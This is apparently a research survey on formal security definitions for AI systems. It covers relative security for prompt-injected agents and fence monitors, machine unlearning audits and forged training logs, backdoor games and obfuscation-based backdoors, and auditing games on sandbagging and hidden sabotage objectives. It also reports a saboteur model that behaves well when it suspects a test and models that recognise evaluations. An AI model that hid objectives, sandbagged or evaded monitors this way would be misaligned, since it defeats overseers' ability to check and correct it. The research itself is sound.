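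Dongol shows that a relatively secure system can leak much more than its reference system. Suppose a reference agent accepts one guess at a six-digit code and replies whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The attacker can tell any two codes apart in the reference system by guessing one of them. The real agent is therefore relatively secure, although it reveals the entire code and the reference agent reveals one bit. A simulator would have to output the code after a single guess, and for a random code it would succeed about twice in a million attempts.

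A stricter version, *uniform* relative security, requires a fixed rule that translates the attacker's input to the agent into input to the reference agent without using the secrets. In the example, the rule must therefore produce the same guess whatever the secret is. If that guess is 123456, the reference agent gives the same reply whether the secret is 271828 or 314159. It doesn't leak what the real agent leaks, so the real agent fails to meet the definition.

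Three of Dongol's proof methods, including the one for Meeting Reply, establish even more. They provide one function that translates the attacker's input and another that computes what the attacker sees from what the reference agent reveals. Together these functions serve as a simulator, but their computation time has no limit, and the first may read all of the attacker's input before it produces any output.

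Relative security sets no limit on computing power and makes no allowance for negligible errors, so any difference in what the attacker sees counts, even one between two ciphertexts that nobody could decrypt.

### Noninterference

The classical alternative is *noninterference*, which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the secrets. Meeting Reply fails this definition even without an injection, because the reply contains Alice's calendar. A *declassification* policy can permit certain disclosures, but someone has to write one for each task. Relative security uses the reference agent's behaviour as the policy.

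This saves work but gives up a safeguard. If the planner misunderstands Alice and includes her medical records in every reply, the reference agent sends them too, so sending them doesn't violate relative security. A written policy could have forbidden it. Dongol partly addresses this with a theorem about limits on disclosure. If one can prove that the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, for example, then the same limit holds for every relatively secure agent with the same plan and monitor.

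Garby and colleagues keep noninterference and make the exceptions explicit. Their small programming language for agents labels every value to record whether it is secret or untrusted. Language models' output is partly random, so the noninterference theorem concerns probabilities. It applies to every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, but does not cover what an attacker learns from whether a run finishes. To treat an untrusted value as trusted, a programmer has to write this into the program, where a reviewer can find it, and doing so leaves the guarantee about secrets intact.

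Their results also suggest that an agent's design affects how much strict rules limit its usefulness. Their agent, with its protections always on, completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL, a leading defence, with its policy checks off. CaMeL completed half as many with the checks on.

Both papers show that labels alone can miss a leak. In one of Dongol's examples, modelled on CaMeL's normal mode, a separate model answers a question after reading Alice's private notes and an attacker's email. The agent then sends the attacker 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Neither number is secret, so the message passes the label check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them. Noninterference and relative security both reject this agent because they compare whole runs. Dongol did not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed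 to prevent this leak.

### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol applies relative security to 25 small agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. For five of the other six, the verdict depends on what the attacker can see or how the model behaves, and for the sixth, on whether the system keeps the changes that an injected program makes to the agent's memory. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only one or two attacks. For example, one agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter from a fixed address. It withstands the two injections in the case study, but a third could tell it to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if the bit is 1. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request arrives then learns the bit.

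Two examples about approval show how much it can matter what the attacker observes. In the first, Alice approves each reply before the agent sends it, but the monitor only records that the agent may send one message. An injection can use up this permission to send private data, and the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply. In the second, the monitor allows only the exact text that Alice approved, so an injected message gets through only if it matches that text. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing. But a matching message goes out one step early, so an attacker who also sees when it is sent learns that the private data equal Alice's reply.

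The most general positive result is about a *fence*, a rule that makes the monitor withdraw certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool an injection could call and the monitor never restores them, the agent is relatively secure for every plan. The proof matches the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same in both.

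The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker does not see how long each step takes. Within these limits, the attacker may choose how the model responds to any text. This is more pessimistic than a game against one particular trained model. *Spotlighting*, for example, marks untrusted text and instructs the model not to obey it. Under this assumption it fails for every possible marking, because some conceivable model would obey marked text just as another obeys unmarked text. Whether any existing model does so is a question for experiments.

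Dongol's theory and case studies are written in about 31,600 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked them all. A mistake in the proofs is therefore unlikely, but Isabelle cannot check whether the definition captures what users need.

The definition doesn't cover injections that make an agent do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting Alice's files. It also excludes systems of several agents, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Finally, it excludes agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

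### A monitor that denies everything

Dongol acknowledges that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, and that designers must check separately whether the agent completes its task. Such a monitor counts as secure because the reference agent uses it too. It makes both agents equally useless, so the two still match. The password protocol that sends no messages showed a similar gap, but that one came from the trusted party's rules.

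For the same reason, a stricter monitor can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a report to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same report by fetching a web page. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the monitor now blocks email, the reference agent reveals nothing, but the agent still leaks the report through the web page. It is therefore no longer relatively secure, even though it discloses no more than before.

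Relative security also does not compose the way UC security does. The agent that summarises Alice's email is secure if it can only read her inbox or only fetch web pages, but if it can do both, it leaks her account number. A designer therefore has to analyse each combination of tools as a whole.

### Universal composability between agents

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) applies universal composability (UC) to communication between agents. Each owner sets a policy that specifies whom their agent may contact, who may contact it, how many sessions it may join, how many messages it may send in each, and how long it may remain active. Avizheh and colleagues model communication under these policies in the UC framework and prove that their protocols realise the model, even against attackers with quantum computers. The protocols also tie each message to the agent that sent it and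 to that agent's owner.

To limit an agent to 20 messages in a session, for example, its software picks a random value and applies a hash function to it 20 times. The owner signs the final value. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step further back in the chain, and the recipient hashes it to check that the result matches the previous value. After 20 messages, the agent has no values left to reveal.

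These guarantees do not cover the language model's behaviour. Avizheh and colleagues assume that agents have "trusted direct access to an LLM engine", and their policies limit who communicates and how much. An agent that obeys an injection can send a reset code in its first permitted message without violating these policies.

One could treat such an agent as corrupted, since corrupted agents can behave arbitrarily in the model and the limit on messages still applies to them. But the attacker in the model has to choose which agents to corrupt before they start communicating, whereas an injection can arrive mid-session. The record of who sent what is also less useful here. If an email makes Alice's agent send a malicious request, the record identifies Alice and her agent rather than the email's author.

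## Removing training data from a model

A company that trained a model on someone's records may later have to remove them, for example because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The model may have memorised the records, so deleting them from the company's files isn't enough. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove their influence from the model. Ideally, the resulting model would be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the records. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper methods that approximate the result. The ideal has a precise definition, but nobody can check it by inspecting a single model, and a model that meets it may still recite a deleted text.

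### What a published average reveals

The retraining ideal is less demanding than an earlier ideal for databases. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. This is the analogue of semantic security, with published statistics in place of a ciphertext. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that a useful database cannot meet Dalenius's goal in general.

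In their example, Terry Gross's exact height is private, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This hint reveals little by itself. If the attacker then learns from a database's published statistics that the average is, say, 66 inches, the attacker can work out that she is 64 inches tall. A simulator that has the hint but no access to the database cannot.

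The proof constructs such a hint for any useful database. If readers can learn the published facts exactly, it goes like this:

1. The database lets its readers learn a string w that they could not have guessed, such as a table of illnesses by age group.
2. Someone who knows the raw data picks a secret y about a person. From w they compute a string r, as long as y, that looks random to anyone who doesn't know w.
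3. The attacker receives y ⊕ r as a hint, along with a random seed for computing r from w.
4. The attacker reads w from the database, computes r and recovers y.
5. The simulator has the hint but not w. To the simulator, y ⊕ r is a one-time pad encryption of y, so it learns nothing.

Adding noise to the statistics doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can still recover r from an approximate w by using a version of step 2 with error correction. Encryption avoids the problem because the receiver has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the attacker on a database is one of the readers it is meant to inform.

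Dwork and Naor accept that their attacker is arguably contrived. Still, the attacker learns a secret, whereas the test that defeats simulators for ordinary encryption reveals nothing new. Only a less useful database could have prevented the attacker from learning the secret. Removing Terry Gross's record would not have helped, because the attack works even if she was never in the database.

### Differential privacy

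*Differential privacy*, which Dwork and Frank McSherry defined in 2006, therefore asks how much difference one person's record makes. It compares databases D₁ and D₂ that are identical except that one of them contains an additional record. A randomised procedure K for publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if for all such pairs, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in S].

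If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the statistics and would reject Terry Gross with probability 10% if her record were absent. If her record is present, the probability is at most about 11%. The insurer may still learn her height, but her own record has little effect on the outcome.

For a group of c people, the factor grows to e^(cε). With ε = 0.1 and 50 people, it is about 148. Some growth is necessary because the statistics are supposed to reveal facts about large groups, so ε is usually a fixed number rather than a negligible one. This choice also resolves the conflict between confidentiality and usefulness that Villa and colleagues describe.

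### The retrained model as the ideal

The definition of unlearning measures the distance between models in the same way. Let A be the training algorithm and D the training data. A deletion request divides D into a *forget set* F and a *retain set* R. The unlearning algorithm U receives the trained model, D and F, and outputs a new model. In the form that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, U provides *(ε, δ)-certified unlearning* if there is a reference algorithm A′ such that for every forget set F and every set S of models,

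Pr[U(A(D), D, F) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A′(R) is in S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The natural choice for A′ is retraining. The parameter ε limits how much likelier an outcome can be on one side than on the other, and δ allows for rare exceptions. If both are zero and A′ is retraining, the unlearning is *exact*.

The reference algorithm serves as the simulator because it produces a similar model from the retained data alone. The definition limits how well any test can tell the two models apart, even with unlimited computing power, but it allows differences larger than cryptographers would consider negligible. It also needs a separate requirement that the model be useful. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the definition perfectly by replacing its model with a blank one after every deletion request, since the reference algorithm could also output a blank model.

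If the training algorithm is ε-differentially private, the company can respond to a request to remove one record by leaving the model unchanged, because retraining without that record would change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. For 50 records, the same argument gives only a factor of e^(50ε).

A company may keep traces of a record outside its model. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) compares everything the company still stores and what others have seen with an ideal execution in which the company never received the deleted data. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) objects that this definition rules out any service whose core function reveals users' information. A social network would fail it once other users had read a post, even if the network later deleted the post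 completely. The paper proposes another simulation-based definition, inspired by zero-knowledge proofs, that such services can meet.

### A game for deleted records

A *membership inference attack* tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, turn it into a game for unlearning:

1. The challenger splits a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
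2. It trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then applies the unlearning algorithm to the forget set.
3. It tosses a coin. The attacker receives the unlearned model and can draw records from either the forget set or the test set, depending on the coin.
4. The attacker guesses which set the records come from.

The attacker's advantage is the difference between its chances of answering "test set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible splits. Without the average, an attacker could have a large advantage even against retraining. For example, an attacker might assign every sharp photograph to the forget set. If the forget set happens to contain sharp photographs and the test set blurred ones, this attacker is always right, although a retrained model has seen neither set. If the two sets are swapped, the retrained model stays the same and the attacker is always wrong. Tu and colleagues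 prove that these effects cancel in the average, so every attacker has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining. Evaluations that report an attack's success on a single split lack this guarantee.

Certified unlearning limits the advantage in this game. With retraining as the reference and δ = 0, replacing the unlearned model with a retrained one changes each of the two chances by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The advantage is therefore at most twice this amount, or about 10% for ε = 0.1.

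A small advantage does not imply certified unlearning, because the game averages over records. Suppose a method fails completely for one record in 100 and works perfectly for the rest. An attacker who sees one random record has an advantage of about 1%, but the people whose records are exposed have no protection. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that nearly all evaluations use random records, even though models memorise some records far more than others. The game could instead let the attacker choose the data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) mentions this option but rejects it, because it focuses on datasets that people would actually use to train a model.

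Both the game and the certified definition give the attacker only the new model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that compare the models from before and after unlearning to identify or reconstruct deleted records. Retraining does not prevent these attacks, because the difference between the two models reveals the deleted record.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no one can establish unlearning from the model alone. At each step of training a neural network, the algorithm takes a *minibatch* of records, works out how each record would change the network's weights, and applies the average change. Different minibatches can produce almost the same average change. An owner who wants to avoid unlearning a record can therefore replace each minibatch in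 the training log that contains the record with one that doesn't but leads to nearly the same weights. The *forged* log shows a way to reach the model without the record, even though the owner hasn't changed any weights.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a step that had used the record, they assembled random minibatches of 1,000 other examples and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. The resulting weights were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the originals. They also proved that an owner who can draw unlimited data and use arbitrarily large minibatches can forge a log to within any tolerance above zero.

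An auditor must allow small discrepancies, because repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different rounding errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors and found that existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor with the full log can therefore detect these forgeries. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a perfect forgery made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

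Their reply makes logs more credible as evidence, but someone who has only the final weights still cannot tell how the owner obtained them. This is a serious objection to definitions that require only weights that retraining *could* have produced. The objection is weaker against certified unlearning, because that definition concerns the distribution of models an algorithm outputs, and a single model is one sample from it.

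The definition also rules out an owner who never changes the model. The reference algorithm receives only the retain set, whereas a forger knows which record to conceal. Suppose two models share a retain set, but one was also trained on Alice's record and the other on Bob's. If the owner leaves both unchanged after deletion requests, both must resemble the output of the same reference algorithm, and therefore each other. The owner fails this requirement if the models have memorised the records, because their outputs will then differ.

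Users therefore need evidence about the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes that the owner prove in zero knowledge that it ran the unlearning computation, and adds defences against two known ways of forging minibatches.

### Text that survives retraining

Even perfect retraining may leave the deleted content in the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They gave a model the first half of 50-token passages from its training data (tokens are words or parts of words) and collected the passages it completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

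The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some remained as shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that shared shorter fragments with the passages, the completion rate fell to about 1%. They constructed training data that contained no long fragment of a chosen text but caused a model to reproduce it word for word.

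By the definitions above, the retrained model has unlearned the passages exactly, and no attacker has any advantage in Tu and colleagues' game. Similarly, others could infer Terry Gross's height without her record. Whether this matters depends on why the data is being deleted. Someone who withdraws a record may be satisfied if it no longer influences the model. A publisher who wants a model to stop reciting a book, or a developer who wants to remove dangerous instructions, needs the content itself removed from the model.

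If the goal is to keep a model from producing certain content, the forget set would have to include every document from which the model could reconstruct that content, and it may be impossible to list them all. An alternative is a game in which the attacker wins by extracting the content from the model. The game would then have to specify how close a paraphrase must be to count as extraction, which is hard to write into the challenger's program.

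### Tests of unlearned models

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a membership game to test the certified definition. In their experiments on small photographs, they selected 4,500 candidate images. In each run, they added a random half to the training data and then unlearned it, and they never used the other half. After 50 practice runs, an auditor examined each new unlearned model and guessed that 1,500 of the images had been in the training data and that another 1,500 had not. A small ε limits how many guesses the auditor is likely to get right, so its score gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

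A common shortcut, continuing to train on only the retained images, gave a bound of 81.5. Increasing the model's error on the forgotten images before this training gave 79.5. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method whose certification proof assumes that the error function has a simple shape, which is not the case for neural networks. The bound was about zero for *model clipping*, whose proof does cover neural networks.

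The large bounds apply to the whole forget set, and ε can grow in proportion to the number of records, so a bound of 80 for 2,250 images is compatible with only about 0.036 per image. That bound refutes the claim that the method matches retraining closely, but it does not show that any one image is exposed. Low bounds are even less informative. The bound for model clipping stayed near zero even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000. On a small network trained on Shakespeare's plays, increasing the error on forgotten text gave a bound of 0.17, although no proof supports that method.

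Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested larger language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their definition requires the unlearned model's *predictions* on test data to be close, on average, to those of a retrained model. They trained copies of each model on the same four datasets in different orders, then unlearned the one that had taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. The three unlearning methods they tried use only the data to be forgotten, as most practical methods for large models do.

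The results depended heavily on the order of the training data. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusal data came first in training, but only by 2.9 if it came last. In a 14-billion-parameter model, two of the methods made refusals more likely if the refusal data came last. The effect on the models' accuracy at school mathematics also varied by over 20% between orders. Sometimes the probability moved from the original refusal to paraphrases of it, and a test that checks only for the original wording would count this as forgetting.

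A model with a single weight v shows why the order of training matters. Suppose its error on the forgotten record is (v − y)², and each unlearning step increases this error by adding 0.1 × (v − y) to v. If two models trained in different orders start unlearning with different weights, the gap between them grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models and conclude that such a method cannot bring both models close to the same retrained one. Giving each order of training its own retrained model as the target does not solve the problem, because the distance between the two targets is fixed, so at least one model must miss its target if unlearning continues long enough. The theorem does not cover methods that also use the retained data.

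Yu and colleagues did not measure how far their language models were from retrained ones, which would have required retraining. Membership attacks don't require retraining, but they are weak against language models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tested five of the best attacks on three open models, using text whose presence in the training data could be checked. In two subject areas, the attacks ranked a random training passage above a random unused one 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attack that detects nothing after unlearning might have detected nothing before it either, so testers need to run it on the original model first.

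## Backdoors, hidden objectives and intent in AI models

A company that unlearns a record has a clear ideal to aim for, a model retrained without that record. For other properties of AI models, the ideal is disputed or missing. A buyer wants a model without *backdoors*, hidden changes that make it misbehave on particular inputs. An auditor wants to know whether a model pursues an objective that it conceals, and a user wants a model that tries to do what the user wants. Backdoors have precise simulation-based and game-based definitions, but each assumes limits on the attacker that a real attacker might not respect. Researchers study hidden objectives with games whose results depend on who planted the objectives and how. The obvious simulation-based definition of intent compares the model with a trusted person, but it rejects some good models and accepts some bad ones.

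### A game with a random trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The developer could secretly make the model approve any return whose address follows a certain pattern, and sell this service to tax evaders. The model could still be right about nearly all ordinary returns.

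In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues had shown that a developer can plant a backdoor so well that no efficient test tells the model from an honest one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input when it arrives. Their game concerns functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some class F:

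1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function f from F.
2. The challenger draws the trigger, x*, at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The challenger tosses a coin and gives the defender either f and a new random input, or f* and x*. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D.
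5. The defender wins if it accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one.

A class is defendable if some defender wins with probability close to 1 against every attacker, including one who knows the defender's method. Refuting a claim that a class is defendable therefore requires showing that every defender fails, much as refuting a simulation-based claim requires ruling out every simulator. By contrast, a single attack is enough to refute a claim that a signature scheme is secure.

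The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could not tell which function is the original. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* from the start, it could in effect remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing f to output 1 only on x* and f* to output 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with a single 1 in a random place, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

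### Which classes are defendable

With unlimited computing power, the best defence is to learn the function again. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function it was given, learns a new function from these examples alone and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. At least four times in five, the sample contains no input on which f and f* disagree, so the attacker's change does not affect the prediction. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the given function's output.

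How well the defence works depends on the class's *VC dimension*, d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best achievable probability of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε. If d is a million, ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor may affect, must be far less than one in a million for the defence to be reliable. An attacker who changes more inputs is harder to catch, because the change looks like ordinary variation within the class.

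Relearning can take exponential time, but this defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples. Efficient defence is sometimes possible even without efficient learning. For example, in a class of functions that take their answers from a random oracle, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose.

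A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. It can be defended against backdoors without any learning, by rejecting any input that requires unusually many questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million requires 30 or more questions. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions to single them out.

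For general programs, expressed as circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a pseudorandom function with a secret key K and a one-bit output, and publishes an obfuscated version as f.
2. When it learns x*, it makes a *punctured* key, which computes the same function everywhere except at x*. To anyone who has only this key, the true value at x* looks like a coin toss.
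3. It builds a circuit that uses the punctured key and contains the wrong answer for x*, and publishes the obfuscated circuit as f*.

f* passes for f because both are indistinguishable from a third circuit, which is f* with the correct answer stored for x*. The third circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in one stored bit, and telling which bit is correct would require predicting the value that the punctured key hides.

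### Comparison with a clean model

Goldwasser and colleagues define protection against backdoors by comparison with an ideal. The defender specifies a *canonical* distribution of clean models, such as those an honest training run would produce. A *mitigator* turns the suspect model into a new one. The mitigator is secure if, for any suspect model that is accurate enough on average, the new model is also accurate and its distribution is almost the same as the canonical one. The attacker's choice of suspect model therefore makes almost no difference to the result. Users have to trust the canonical distribution and choose a measure of "almost the same" that covers everything they care about.

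A defender can correct a model's answers without finding out whether it has a backdoor. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule in modular arithmetic, so that f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u) for every u. To answer a query x, the defender picks a random u, runs the suspect model on u and x − u, and adds the two outputs. Each of these two inputs, taken alone, is random. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the sum is therefore right at least 98% of the time, even if x is a trigger, and a majority vote over several values of u is more reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues had to modify the method for real numbers, because x − u is no longer uniformly distributed over the permitted range. The number of times the defender must run the model still does not grow with the number of variables, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes more examples for each additional variable. This saving matters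 because without it the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

The two definitions differ in nearly every choice:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The attacker chooses the original function | Nature chooses, and the answers nearly follow a known kind of rule |
| Input under attack | Random | The attacker chooses |
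| Access to the model | Full description | Questions and answers only |
| Goal | Detect an answer that differs from the original's | Produce a model or an answer close to the canonical one |

A developer who sells tax evasion to anyone who asks doesn't choose the clients' tax returns, so this case resembles the random trigger. If the developer instead wants to protect one friend, they choose the input, and only the second definition covers that case. But the known mitigators for that definition need simple rules, and fraud probably doesn't follow a simple rule.

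### Poisoned labels and access to training

An attacker who can only influence the training data is weaker than the one in either definition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who trains a model on examples labelled by a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender who obtains as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. Training therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

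Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule would require solving a hard problem from lattice cryptography. The theorem does not contradict the result about circuits, because the attacker in that result writes the function directly. The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and obtaining these may be the hardest part in practice.

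Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. In this analogy, D stands for the training inputs, f for a cooperative model, f* for the deceptive one and x* for an input on which it stops cooperating. They note that the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's triggers need not be random. Relearning is also an unsatisfying defence if learning produced the deception.

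A developer, however, can watch the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key K could recognise the trigger immediately. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues began this work, describes a plan based on the same idea. Because a finished model could be obfuscated, ARC wants to record each structure as training adds it to the weights. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet stated this as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

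### Auditing games

Researchers study hidden objectives by training models to have them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise with one such model, trained by Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

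This suggests that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why such exercises are hard to repeat. Auditors who have learned the answer cannot take part again, their skill varies, and there are too few of them for good statistics.

Auditors who know that every model in the game has a hidden objective also have no reason to worry about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added decoys to a game about *sandbagging*, which means hiding one's abilities in a test. A red team trained five models. Two performed worse unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team spent 160 person-hours prompting the models and examining their internal activity, but classified only one correctly.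 It missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct answer made every sandbagging model show its full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Sandbagging was therefore easier to remove than to detect, as was the case with the backdoors.

Two studies in early 2026 had better results with easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. With its help, a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because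 clear evidence in individual conversations was lost in the summaries and averages.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditor with an AI agent so that the game could be repeated. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 games against each model, with up to ten guesses per game. It succeeded in 35.5% of games using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, in which another model writes varied text for the target to continue. A more capable agent might do better.

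### What success against planted objectives proves

How the AuditBench models learned their behaviours greatly affected how often the agent identified them. When a model had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, the agent identified it more than 80% of the time with the best tool. When models had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing, the tool hardly helped. Which auditing method works better also depends on which behaviours the red team plants. Using ordinary conversation, the agent found a behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 games and one about deferring to users in 17. Using summaries from another auditing program, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 games and the deference behaviour in 41.

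One can state exactly how far a result carries over. Let Q be the distribution from which the red team draws objectives, including the ways of planting them, and let P describe what real training produces. If nothing is more than c times as likely under P as under Q, then

failure rate under P ≤ c × failure rate under Q.

Suppose real training is at most c times as likely as a red team to produce any given objective. If c were 10, an auditor who misses 2% of planted objectives would miss at most 20% of real ones. But nobody knows c, and if real training can produce an objective that no red team would think of planting, no value of c is large enough. The encryption games avoid this problem because the attacker chooses the messages, so the guarantee covers the worst case and not just an average.

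The direction of the error is also unclear. Taylor and colleagues note that behaviour a red team trains in directly may be better hidden than behaviour that arises by accident, but they suspect that a model locked with a password is easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. The human auditor's perfect score is also compatible with fairly low accuracy, because a method that is right only 55% of the time would still classify five independent models correctly in about one game in 20.

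A simulation-based definition would require the audited model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the hidden objective. When a red team plants the objective, it can also train this reference model, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their benign models. Even these benign models showed more general misbehaviour than Anthropic's released models, which made the comparison harder. For a real model, producing the reference would require knowing which part of the training created the objective.

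### Models that recognise a test

An audit also assumes that a model behaves during the audit as it would in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, can break this assumption. The assumption can be stated as an indistinguishability game in which the attacker has to tell audit prompts from real ones. If no efficient attacker has an advantage above η, then

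failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the audit + η.

If no efficient procedure can distinguish test prompts from real ones with advantage greater than η, the model's misbehaviour rate in real conversations exceeds its rate in tests by at most η. Otherwise one could distinguish the prompts by giving them to the model and guessing "real" whenever it misbehaves. This argument requires an efficient way to recognise misbehaviour. With η = 5%, a model that never fails in tests could still misbehave in up to 5% of real conversations. If the model can recognise most tests, η is large and the bound rules out very little.

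The model itself is one of the possible attackers in this game, so an auditor cannot show that η is small by testing weaker programs. Using real prompts makes η smaller, but an audit also has to cover dangerous situations that have not yet occurred, which someone has to invent.

In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an employee orders a saboteur to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur writes that the situation may be a test and that following the rules in a test could earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and it refuses the order. The auditor could read this reasoning, which showed that the model was a saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any saboteur to behave well whenever it noticed a test, and they list this among the limits of their result.

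Such a model has a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of signs of testing. It can agree with a cooperative model on every audit prompt and differ on most real ones, so a small ε measured on audit prompts does not imply a small ε on real prompts.

### Whether "trying" can be made formal

Under one informal definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. The word "trying" allows for mistakes. An assistant that books the wrong hotel because it misjudged the user's taste is still aligned, but one that conceals a plan because it knows the user would object is not. Many kinds of misunderstanding fall between these two cases, and the definition does not specify how serious one must be before the AI no longer counts as trying.

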